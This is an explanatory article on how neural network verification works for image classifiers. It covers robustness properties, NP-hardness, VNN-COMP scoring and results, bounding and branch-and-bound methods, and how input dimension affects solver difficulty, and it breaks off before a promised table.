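# How Neural Network Verification Scales Across Image Datasets and Input Dimensions

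## The question a verifier is asked and the answers it can give

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a trained network meets a specification on every input in a given set. For image classifiers, the specification is usually robustness, which means that a small change to an image should not change the predicted class. Robustness matters because of adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that the network misclassifies them. Attack programs search for such images, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exist. A verifier (or solver) is a program that tries either to prove that no such image exists or to produce one. Some runs finish in seconds, while others take days or never finish.

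### The property

An image classifier receives an image as a list x of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale image and three per pixel for a colour one. The length of the list is the input dimension. The network passes the list through layers of neurons to compute a score for each class, s₁(x), s₂(x) and so on, and predicts the class with the highest score. Each neuron computes z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant, and applies an activation function to it. The most common activation function in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z). A positive z passes through unchanged (the neuron is active) and a negative z becomes 0 (the neuron is inactive). The output of a ReLU network is a linear function of its input as long as no neuron switches state.

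The margin of an image x whose correct class is k is

μ(x) = sₖ(x) − max sⱼ(x), with the maximum over all classes j other than k.

The network classifies x correctly when μ(x) is positive. Local robustness extends this requirement to nearby images. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (Postovan and Erașcu, 2023) defines a traffic-sign classifier as locally ε-robust at x if no change τ with ‖τ‖∞ ≤ ε alters the label. The maximum norm ‖τ‖∞ is the largest change to any single input value, so the allowed images fill a box around x with sides of length 2ε. The verifier's task is to show that the minimum of μ over this ε-box is positive.

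The files that solvers read describe a counterexample to the property rather than the property itself. For a traffic-sign image of 30 by 30 pixels, Postovan and Erașcu's file declares 2,700 input variables and 43 output variables. With ε = 10, an input whose original value is 24 may lie anywhere from 14 to 34. The file then lists 42 alternatives, in each of which another class scores at least as high as class 38, the expected one. An answer of "unsat" therefore means that no counterexample exists and the property is verified, while "sat" means that the property is falsified.

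Postovan and Erașcu give ε in raw pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. Many other papers rescale pixels to the range 0 to 1, so a radius of 10 becomes 10/255, or about 0.039. Two radii can be compared directly only if they are on the same scale.

### The answers

An instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit. The solver can verify the property, falsify it, or leave the instance unsolved. Falsification is the easiest result to check, because anyone can run the network once on the counterexample and look at the scores. An instance is unsolved if the solver runs out of time, crashes, meets a layer it does not support, or finishes and reports "unknown".

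Some tools report "unknown" by design. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe SobolBox, which gives this answer for any network with more than 21,201 inputs, the limit of its sampling method. Another tool, SuperSimple, runs an attack, computes a lower bound on the margin, and reports "unknown" if neither is decisive. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the competition's main track (46%). The winner, α,β-CROWN, also uses branch and bound, which splits an undecided problem into cases, and it solved 3,164 (94%). The competition's count of "verified" instances includes both proofs and counterexamples, and only 1,982 of α,β-CROWN's 3,164 answers were proofs.

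A sound verifier never proves a false property, and a complete one always reaches an answer if it has enough time and memory. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove that *Reluplex*, an early and influential solver for ReLU networks, is both. It is complete because every ReLU can be split into an active case and an inactive case. Each combination of cases leaves a linear problem that standard methods can solve, and a network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ combinations, so the procedure must end. But 2ⁿ may be far more cases than any computer could work through, so even a complete verifier can leave instances unsolved under a time limit. An incomplete verifier such as SuperSimple may stop without an answer however long the limit, because its lower bound can be negative while the true minimum margin is positive.

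A verifier's theoretical soundness assumes exact arithmetic and a program without bugs. In practice, solvers mostly compute in floating point, and some competition entries are not meant to be sound in every mode. SobolBox infers its "unsat" answers from sampled outputs, and NNV can fall back on a method with only probabilistic guarantees. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. The highest count, 955 for a new tool called Agate, was partly due to a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

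### The image data

The table gives the input dimension of the image sets that recur in this literature.

| Image set | What the images show | Classes | Values per image | Input dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 10 | 28 × 28 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 |
| German traffic signs, 30 pixels a side | Colour photographs of road signs | 43 | 30 × 30 × 3 | 2,700 |
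| German traffic signs, 48 pixels a side | The same | 43 | 48 × 48 × 3 | 6,912 |
| German traffic signs, 64 pixels a side | The same | 43 | 64 × 64 × 3 | 12,288 |
| TinyImageNet, as used in the competition | Colour photographs of objects and animals | 200 | 56 × 56 × 3 | 9,408 |
| ImageNet | Larger colour photographs of objects and animals | 1,000 | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |

Networks trained on the same dataset can have different input dimensions. The smallest traffic-sign network has fewer inputs than a CIFAR-10 network, and the largest has four times as many. For TinyImageNet, Ladner and colleagues list 9,408 inputs in their overview of the benchmarks, but the description of that benchmark gives the image size as 64 × 64 × 3, or 12,288 inputs. The lower figure matches images cropped to 56 × 56 pixels.

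The perturbed dimension is the number of inputs a property allows to vary, and it can be much smaller than the input dimension. The competition's ImageNet instances all use one network with 138 million parameters, but the changes they allow range from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The number of classes also matters, though less, because a proof must rule out every rival class. This means 9 comparisons for MNIST, 42 for the traffic signs and 999 for ImageNet.

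### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which one can quickly check a proposed solution to a "yes" case. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, since a fast general method for one would give a fast method for every problem in NP. In verification, the answer is "yes" if a counterexample exists, and the counterexample is the solution to check. If the network is robust, the answer is "no", and nobody knows whether every such case has a comparably short proof.

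The proof turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true-or-false conditions to hold, and the problem is to find an assignment that satisfies all the clauses. Write true as 1 and false as 0. A clause over q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which one ReLU computes, and which equals 1 if any of the three is true and 0 otherwise. The negation of x is 1 − x. Adding up the clause outputs gives the number of clauses exactly when all of them hold, so a solver that could quickly decide whether the network can reach that total could quickly solve 3-SAT. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the original argument. It set no limit on how many digits a counterexample might need, and its device for keeping continuous inputs close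 to 0 or 1 let through inputs that match no satisfying assignment. They repaired both, and showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

The theorem covers the whole family of instances and doesn't give a running time for a particular network, image and radius. Unless P = NP, no complete verifier runs in polynomial time on all instances, so some will exceed any practical time limit however good the software becomes. Others can be solved much faster than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance that had 300 ReLUs each, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, yet the solver proved several properties because it could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search.

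More recent theory accounts for the input dimension. A network with ℓ layers, d inputs and at most n neurons in each hidden layer can divide its input space into roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) regions, on each of which it is linear. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that enumerating these regions is essentially the best general method, under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of satisfiability problems. The count covers the whole input space. Enumerating that many regions would be infeasible even for MNIST, where d = 784, but a small ε-box meets few of them if most neurons keep a single state throughout the box.

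*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that verifying a network with no activation functions reduces to a linear program, whatever the input dimension. Sälzer and Lange show that verification takes polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed bound. A neuron that provably stays in one state over the box is linear there, so it does not add to this number. The theory thus suggests looking at how many neurons can still switch before looking at how many pixels the image has.

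Soltanalian (2026) shows in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that, under standard assumptions, adding random noise to every weight of a worst-case network does not make exact verification fast for every such network. This holds even at a noise level that stays fixed as the network grows, so the difficulty does not depend only on coefficients that line up exactly. Soltanalian notes that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

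The evidence for those has to come from running solvers. In the proposer's tests for one 2026 competition benchmark, α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out. For one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, 1,433 of the 10,000 runs timed out, while other images took less than ten seconds. The runs on that network differed only in the image, with the same weights, radius and input dimension.

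### The competition behind much of the evidence

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. Participants submit solvers and benchmarks, a benchmark being a set of related instances, and the organisers run the solvers on rented Amazon machines. The hardware is fixed in price more than in kind. Each team chooses one of three machines of equal cost:

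- 8 processor cores, 61 GB of memory and a V100 graphics card
- 32 cores, 128 GB and an A10G graphics card
- 64 cores, 256 GB and no graphics card

Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance, and these limits may total at most six hours. Two benchmarks exceeded this cap in 2026, at 15 and 11.5 hours, but neither was about image classification. In 2022 the total had to be between three and six hours, according to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023). Since the total is limited, more instances mean less time for each. The traffic-sign benchmark has 45 instances with 480 seconds each, TinyImageNet has 200 with 100 seconds each, and the ImageNet benchmark has 18 with an average of 20 minutes. A timeout on TinyImageNet is therefore much weaker evidence of difficulty than a timeout on ImageNet.

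A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout, an error or an "unknown" scores 0. A solver with 40 correct answers and three wrong ones scores −50, less than a solver that answered nothing, so the score doesn't show what share of instances a solver solved. The organisers also rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best solver gets 100, however many instances it left unsolved.

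For most instances, nobody knows the true answer in advance. When two solvers disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. So a false proof goes undetected if no other solver finds a counterexample, which weakens the evidence for hard instances. To address this, SAT ReLU encodes, much as the NP-completeness proof does, 100 random 3-SAT formulas with known answers, and SoundnessBench includes hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss.

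The main rule change in 2026 concerned what makes a counterexample valid. Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that, because of rounding, some inputs in the previous round violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. The organisers published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The top of the ranking differed little between the two sets, but *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 55 incorrect results for SobolBox in one set and 437 in the other.

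Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the allowed set, and the organisers rerun it in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points and can show that another solver's proof is false. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the counterexample still earns full points but cannot count against another solver. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because small differences in arithmetic may still change which side of the decision boundary a very close input falls on.

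The 2026 round also introduced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the language used to write benchmark properties, and the organisers published their evaluation platform so that others can run the same tests on their own machines. The points, the nominal six hours and the choice of machines were unchanged from 2025, by which time the organisers had already dropped a bonus for speed.

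## How a verifier spends its time on one instance

Most solvers work through an instance in stages, from fastest to slowest, and stop at the first stage that settles it. They search for a counterexample, compute a rough lower bound on the margin, tighten that bound, and then split the problem into cases. They settle easy instances before splitting, but spend nearly all their time on the cases in hard ones, because each case needs its own bound and there can be millions of them.

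A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to take through every stage by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, write z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and let

h₁ = max(0, z₁), h₂ = max(0, z₂), μ = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂.

The solver has to show that the margin μ is positive on the whole square. The sum h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁ when both neurons are active, x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ when only one is, and 0 when neither is. The sum therefore never exceeds 2, so the true minimum margin is 0.5.

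### Searching for a counterexample

The usual attack is projected gradient descent. It starts at a random point in the ε-box and computes the gradient of the margin, which gives each input's effect on μ. It moves every input a small step in the direction that lowers μ and returns any input that has left the box to its edge. After a fixed number of steps, it starts again from another random point. A step takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass through the network, so thousands of steps are practical. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, note that such attacks often expose non-robust instances quickly, which leaves the robust ones as the harder test of a solver.

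In the example, one attack starts at (0.5, 0.2), where both neurons are active and μ = 2.5 − 2x₁. It lowers μ by raising x₁ until it reaches the edge at x₁ = 1, where μ = 0.5. Another attack starts at (−0.5, 0), where both neurons are inactive. It doesn't move, because μ is constant at 2.5 there and the gradient is zero. Neither attack finds a counterexample.

### Interval bounds

Suppose each input xᵢ lies within ε of its original value x̂ᵢ. A neuron's weighted sum z = Σwᵢxᵢ + b then lies between

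l = Σwᵢx̂ᵢ + b − ε Σ|wᵢ| and u = Σwᵢx̂ᵢ + b + ε Σ|wᵢ|,

and a ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. In later layers the same formula applies, with the midpoint and half-width of each incoming interval in place of x̂ᵢ and ε. Repeating this layer by layer gives a lower bound on the margin for little more than the cost of running the network twice.

In the example, z₁ and z₂ both lie in [−2, 2], so h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 2] and μ ≥ 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This bound is sound but too low to verify the instance, because it is computed as if h₁ and h₂ could both equal 2 at the same input. In fact, h₁ = 2 only at (1, 1) and h₂ = 2 only at (1, −1). Interval bounds treat neurons as independent even though they share inputs, and in a deep network the resulting error grows from layer to layer.

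The intervals also divide the neurons into stable and unstable ones. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the ReLU keeps one state throughout the box and is linear there, so the neuron is stable. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. Troxell and colleagues define the unstable fraction U as the share of ReLU neurons whose interval bounds span zero. In the example, U = 1. U depends on the bounds as well as the network, since a tighter method may show that a neuron counted as unstable never switches state.

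They also measure how loose the intervals are by taking the smallest margin that sampling finds in the box, subtracting the interval lower bound, and dividing by the size of the sampled margin. In the example, if sampling finds the true minimum, the result is (0.5 + 1.5)/0.5 = 4. In a benchmark of fully connected MNIST networks, 16 of the 90 instances had a value of at least 200,000, a level at which interval bounds alone are useless.

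### Linear bounds

A tighter method replaces each unstable ReLU with two straight lines, one above it and one below:

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) and h ≥ αz, with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u). It is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where it is too high by −ul/(u − l). A neuron therefore adds little error unless its interval extends far on both sides of zero.

To bound the margin from below, the solver works backwards from the output. It replaces h with the lower line where its coefficient is positive and with the upper line where its coefficient is negative, until it has a bound in terms of the inputs alone, μ ≥ Σaᵢxᵢ + c. The minimum of the right-hand side over the box is Σaᵢx̂ᵢ + c − ε Σ|aᵢ|.

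With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line in the example is 1 + z/2, so

μ ≥ 2.5 − (1 + z₁/2) − (1 + z₂/2) = 0.5 − x₁ ≥ −0.5.

The x₂ terms cancel, and interval arithmetic does not account for this. The relaxation gap shrinks from 2 to 1, but the bound is still negative and the instance undecided.

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the solver can adjust the α values by gradient ascent to raise the bound and stop at any step. This is the "α" in α,β-CROWN. (α does not affect the bound in the example, because both neurons have negative coefficients.) The lines for a hidden neuron depend on l and u, and the solver can obtain tight values for these by running the same backward procedure from that neuron. A network may have thousands of hidden neurons and only ten outputs, so computing these intermediate bounds takes much of the time at this stage.

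Even the best choice of lines leaves an error, because the method treats each neuron separately. Troxell and colleagues use this error to build hard instances that are robust by construction. They place neurons in pairs that compute max(0, s + b) and max(0, s + c) from the same value s, with b larger than c. The first output can never be smaller than the second, but bounding each neuron with separate lines allows values where it is, and these errors add up over many pairs. They tested five solvers on 46 such instances with a limit of 600 seconds, and no solver got more than 36 right.

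### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound removes the error one neuron at a time. The solver keeps a list of open subproblems, starting with the original problem. It takes a subproblem from the list and computes a lower bound on μ. If the bound is positive, that subproblem is finished. If not, the solver runs the real network on the input where the bound is lowest. If the margin there is negative, the input is a counterexample and the run ends. Otherwise the solver picks an unstable neuron and adds two subproblems to the list, one with z ≥ 0, where h = z, and one with z ≤ 0, where h = 0. The property is verified when the list is empty.

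The example takes five subproblems, or nodes:

| Node | Case | Lower bound on μ | Its minimum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No neuron fixed | 0.5 − x₁ | −0.5 | Split on h₁ |
| 2 | h₁ inactive | 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 | 0.5 | Verified |
| 3 | h₁ active | 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.5 | Split on h₂ |
| 4 | h₁ active, h₂ inactive | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | Verified |
| 5 | h₁ active, h₂ active | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 | Verified |

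One split may not be enough, as in node 3. The bound there is lowest at (1, 1), where the real margin is 0.5, so the apparent counterexample is false. The whole error comes from h₂, whose upper line gives 1 at that point instead of the true value, 0.

Each split also restricts the inputs, which in node 3 must satisfy z₁ ≥ 0. α,β-CROWN uses this constraint by subtracting βz₁, where β ≥ 0, from the expression for μ. The result is still a valid lower bound because z₁ is not negative. The solver then adjusts β to make the minimum of this bound as large as possible. Here the best β is 0, because (1, 1) already satisfies the constraint.

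Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* that this procedure, like Reluplex, is sound and complete. Its running time depends on how early the bounds turn positive. Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so k of them can require 2ᵏ, but a positive bound at depth d settles all 2ᵏ⁻ᵈ cases below that node. With 60 unstable neurons, for example, a positive bound at depth 10 settles 2⁵⁰ cases in one step.

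Real trees are much smaller than the worst case. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the trees that α,β-CROWN built on five networks. The number of neurons is a poor guide to the size of the search. They report a tree size of 2,535 nodes for a fully connected MNIST network with 1,024 ReLUs, but only 366 for a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with 6,756 ReLUs.

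The size of the search tree also depends on which neuron the solver splits first. In the example the two neurons are symmetric, so the order doesn't matter, but in a large network many splits barely change the bound. Solvers therefore score the unstable neurons by how much a split is likely to help. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the rule used by Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. Marabou adds up how far its current candidate solution is from satisfying each ReLU equation, then splits the neuron with the largest estimated effect on that total.

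A solver can also recompute the intermediate bounds after every split. Fixing one neuron narrows the ranges of later ones, and some become stable without a split of their own. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) presents this tightening as the way to limit the tree's growth. But a full recomputation can take 10 seconds per subproblem, which is too slow for a tree with thousands of nodes. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) give this figure in *Clip-and-Verify* for a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, where 800 to 1,600 of the neurons are unstable. Existing solvers of this type mostly compute the intermediate bounds once, at the root, and then improve only the final bound.

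### Splitting the inputs instead

A solver can also split the input box into smaller boxes. In the example, halving the range of x₁ gives a bound of about 1.17 for x₁ ≤ 0, which proves the property there, and about −0.17 for x₁ ≥ 0, which does not. Halving the second box again gives bounds of 0.7 and 0.1, which completes the proof, also with five nodes. Both neurons are still unstable in the last box, but their intervals have narrowed to [−0.5, 2], which is enough to make the bound positive.

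Splitting the input slightly improves the bounds of many neurons, while splitting a neuron removes that neuron's error completely. Neuron splitting must end once no unstable neurons are left, but an input box can be halved forever. Either approach works with two inputs, but with hundreds of pixels the number of boxes becomes unmanageable, which *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives as its reason for splitting neurons. The solver PyRAT splits inputs for small problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks.

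### Families of solver

Troxell and colleagues group solvers by the kind of proof they build and describe what determines the resources each kind needs. The kind of proof only roughly determines which resource runs out first, since that also depends on the network and the machine.

α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics card. The bounds consist of matrix operations, which such cards do well, and the subproblems are independent of one another, so the card can process large batches together. On small and medium networks it usually runs out of time, because splitting creates new subproblems faster than the card can finish them. On large ones the card's memory can run out first. Storing one linear bound for each of 4,096 neurons in terms of 3,072 CIFAR-10 inputs takes about 50 MB. With the 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet picture it takes about 2.5 GB, and the card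 in the competition machine that α,β-CROWN uses has 24 GB. Early convolutional layers need less, because each neuron there depends on only a small patch of the image.

Mixed-integer programming hands the whole problem to a general optimiser such as Gurobi. Each unstable neuron gets a switch variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not, and four constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

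These constraints force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0, so the encoding is exact. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints on h reduce to the ReLU's lower limits and the upper line of the linear relaxation. The optimiser solves this easier problem at each node and then branches on the switches. Troxell and colleagues also use it to get a more useful answer than yes or no. For each rival class, they find the size of the smallest perturbation that lets it match the correct class's score, and the smallest of these sizes is the critical radius.

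Processor time runs out first here, because every node requires solving a linear program that grows with the network. Zhou and colleagues ran Gurobi inside their branch and bound, stopping it after ten iterations each time. It took 2.47 seconds per round, compared with 0.0028 seconds for their GPU routine, at similar accuracy. α,β-CROWN therefore keeps mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, where it gives the optimiser its own tight lower and upper bounds, l and u.

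SMT solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution, treat "this neuron is active" as a true-or-false statement. The solver assigns values to some of these statements, and a second component checks whether a counterexample could still exist under those values. If not, the solver records the combination that caused the conflict and avoids it from then on. Marabou and NeuralSAT both work this way, though NeuralSAT uses linear bounds and a graphics card for the check. The running time depends on how many partial combinations the solver must try, so time again runs out first, although the recorded conflicts also take up memory.

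The fourth family pushes a whole set of inputs through the network and checks whether the resulting set of outputs contains a violation. CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, which describe a set by a centre and a list of directions in which it extends. A CIFAR-10 box starts with 3,072 directions, and each unstable neuron usually adds another. In the small example, a zonotope gives −0.5, the same as the linear bound, because both use the same upper line. nnenum and NNV use star sets, which add linear constraints to this kind of description. Star sets can represent a ReLU exactly by splitting in two at each unstable neuron. NNV starts with loose sets, tries tighter ones if those fail, and uses exact sets only as a last resort. Memory is often the first limit for this family, since the descriptions grow with every layer and exact propagation can double the number of sets at every unstable neuron.

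These boundaries are becoming less clear. PyRAT ran on a machine without a graphics card in the 2025 competition and on one with a card in 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that 10 of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition used the same type of graphics card.

The hardware can also change which solver does best. Troxell and colleagues ran their tests on a server with 32 processor cores and no graphics card. On 30 instances from a benchmark of convolutional networks, Marabou solved 20, NeuralSAT 18 and α,β-CROWN 15. The ranking also changed with the type of instance. On 14 instances they built from pairs of unstable neurons that can never both be inactive, PyRAT solved all 14, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2. On 31 others, most with a radius just below the critical one, NeuralSAT solved 27, while α,β-CROWN, Marabou and PyRAT each solved 19. These samples are small, but they give no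 reason to expect one family of solvers to do best in every setting.

### Recent gains in the search

Once splitting begins, the running time is roughly N × t / P, where N is the number of subproblems, t is the time to bound one, and P is the number the machine handles at once. Most recent work tries to reduce N, sometimes in ways that increase t.

Cutting planes are extra inequalities that every counterexample must satisfy but that the relaxation can violate. One method, GCP-CROWN, takes them from a mixed-integer optimiser. Another, BICCOS, derives them from branches that the solver has already closed, as *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) explains. Suppose the solver has shown that no counterexample exists with neurons 1 and 5 active and neuron 9 inactive. In terms of the switch variables, every counterexample then satisfies

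a₁ + a₅ − a₉ ≤ 1.

BICCOS adds the inequality, or cut, to all the open subproblems. Before doing so, it tries to drop splits that the proof did not need. A cut that lists every split on the closed branch would not help, because every other branch already differs from that one in at least one split. A shorter cut can rule out combinations of splits elsewhere in the tree.

Domain clipping uses a failed bound to shrink the input box. In the example, the first linear bound, μ ≥ 0.5 − x₁, failed on the whole square, but it does prove that μ is positive wherever x₁ < 0.5. Any counterexample must therefore have x₁ ≥ 0.5, so the solver can discard the rest of the square. On the remaining box, both neurons have the range [−0.5, 2], and the new bound is 0.1. Clipping thus verifies the example in two steps without splitting, whereas splitting took five nodes.

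Clip-and-Verify applies this idea to the constraints from neuron splits as well. The faster of its two versions shrinks the box and then updates the intermediate bounds from stored formulas, which takes 0.3 seconds in the case where a full recomputation takes 10. The slower version tightens the bounds of selected neurons directly.

Zhou and colleagues measured cuts and clipping separately and together on four image benchmarks. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but are divided into 100 classes. The table shows the number of properties proved, and the last column gives their upper limit on the number any solver could prove.

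| Benchmark | β-CROWN alone | With BICCOS cuts | With clipping | With both | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional networks | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10, residual networks | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

Together, the two methods recover 7 of the 9 missing proofs on the small CIFAR-10 networks, but only 12 of the 49 on CIFAR-100. Results on older test networks differ in a similar way. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.3, cuts raise the share of images verified from 71% to 76%, and the upper limit is 76.5%. For a larger CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, cuts and clipping together raise it from 47% to 51.5%, and the upper limit is 65%.

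The best-known figure for Clip-and-Verify, a 96% cut in the number of subproblems, comes from a benchmark on neural controllers rather than images. The count fell from 142 million to 5.3 million, but running time fell by only 27% because each subproblem took longer. On another non-image benchmark, the more compute-intensive version halved the number of subproblems but took 80% longer. Reports of a drop in subproblems should therefore also include running time.

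BMiner, a method by Ren and colleagues, skips nodes in the tree. The lower bound usually rises with each split along a path, so BMiner can estimate where it will turn positive. If the bound is −10 at the root and −8 after two splits, extending that trend in a straight line gives zero after ten splits, so BMiner jumps to the node at that depth. If it overshoots, it searches backwards. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its average time was 17% to 29% lower than that of α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. Individual cases ranged from 45% faster to 17% slower.

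Other work changes the order in which the solver visits subproblems. Oliva, from Zhang and colleagues, first visits those that look most likely to contain a counterexample, which are the ones whose bound is still very negative after many splits. It was up to 80 times faster than plain branch and bound with the same bounds and rule for choosing neurons. The median speedup was about 2.2 times, and in the worst case Oliva took about 50 times as long.

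Nearly all of Oliva's gain came from falsified instances. On verified instances it was about as fast as the plain method, because a proof has to close every branch regardless of the order in which the solver visits them. Ren and colleagues also found that Oliva's advantage was on falsified instances when they ran it and α,β-CROWN on 500 instances with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Oliva falsified 44 and verified 284, while α,β-CROWN falsified 7 and verified 364.

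## Judging how much the input dimension matters

People often blame timeouts on the large number of pixels in an image. The online guide *Verification Scalability* rates even small networks as hard to verify if they have more than 10,000 inputs, and it lists only approximate methods as practical for large networks with that many inputs. The guide gives no measurements to support these ratings, but they can be checked against the 2025 and 2026 competition results. "Dimension" can mean three things here, and a solver may handle one well and another badly.

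### Input dimension and perturbed dimension

A network has the same input dimension for every property, but the perturbed dimension depends on the instance. It is the number of inputs in the property file whose lower and upper limits differ. If another function generates the image, the perturbed dimension is the number of that function's parameters that may vary.

A network can have many more inputs than the property being verified allows to vary. One competition benchmark uses networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts from 400 to 800 sensor readings, but its robustness properties let only 2 to 16 readings vary. Another puts a generator that distorts digits in front of an MNIST classifier. The combined network takes 792 inputs, but the property fixes the 784 that make up the original image, leaving 8 that describe the distortion.

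A property can also have more varying inputs than the change it is meant to model. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a camera moves along or turns about a single axis, so one number determines the picture. But the property lets each of the 5,376 pixel values vary independently within its own range, so its perturbed dimension is 5,376. A counterexample may therefore be a picture that no camera position could produce.

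The competition reports list an "Effective Input Dim" for each benchmark, but this can be much larger than the number of perturbed inputs, so the property file is a safer source for that number. Ladner and colleagues give 792 for the distorted digits, where 8 inputs vary, and about 150,000 for the ImageNet network, VGG-16, although some of its instances change a single pixel.

### Effective gradient dimension

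The third quantity measures how many inputs the margin depends on, and how evenly. Let g be the gradient of the margin μ at a point x, so that gᵢ is the rate at which μ changes with input i. The size of g can be measured in two ways:

‖g‖₁ = Σ|gᵢ| and ‖g‖₂ = √(Σgᵢ²).

Troxell and colleagues define the effective gradient dimension as

d_eff = the average of ‖∇μ(x)‖₁² / ‖∇μ(x)‖₂² over points x sampled from the ε-box.

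A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero where the margin is flat. Each sampled point requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, so the estimate takes little compute compared with a verification run.

An MNIST image has 784 inputs. If the margin depends on only one pixel, with slope 1, then ‖g‖₁ = ‖g‖₂ = 1 and the ratio ‖g‖₁²/‖g‖₂² is 1. If every pixel has slope 1/28, then ‖g‖₁ = 28 and ‖g‖₂ = 1, so the ratio is 784. If the gradient is spread evenly over 100 pixels, the ratio is 100.

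In intermediate cases, the ratio can be large even when one pixel has a much steeper slope than any other. Suppose that one pixel has slope 1 and the other 783 have slope 0.01. Then ‖g‖₁ = 8.83 and ‖g‖₂² ≈ 1.08, so ‖g‖₁²/‖g‖₂² is about 72. Together, the 783 weak pixels can lower the margin nearly eight times as far as the strong one can.

In the two-input example of the previous section, the gradient is (−2, 0) where both neurons are active, (−1, −1) or (−1, 1) where only one is, and zero where neither is. The ratios are 1, 2, 2 and 0, in that order. Each of the four cases covers a quarter of the square, so d_eff = 1.25, while the input dimension and the perturbed dimension are both 2.

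Wherever the gradient is not negligible, the ratio is between 1 and the number of inputs. An average near 0 therefore means the margin was flat at almost every sampled point. If a property holds some inputs fixed, it makes sense to leave those inputs out of the gradient, because they cannot lower the margin.

### How dimension makes verification harder

First, the input dimension matters for solvers that split the input box. Halving the range of every varying input once turns one box into 2ᵈ boxes, where d is the perturbed dimension. With d = 5, that is 32 boxes, and halving every range four times gives about a million, which a graphics card can handle. With all 784 MNIST pixels varying, halving each range just once gives about 10²³⁶ boxes. A solver can split only a few inputs instead, but this helps only if those inputs account for most of the error in its bounds.

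The second way affects every solver, because it concerns the network itself. For a small change τ, the margin changes by about Σgᵢτᵢ. The worst change within the ε-box moves every input by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the margin, so to first order the margin falls by

ε‖g‖₁ = ε √(‖g‖₁²/‖g‖₂²) ‖g‖₂.

If the gradient is spread evenly over d inputs and ‖g‖₂ stays fixed, the drop grows as √d. The table shows both effects for properties in which every input can vary.

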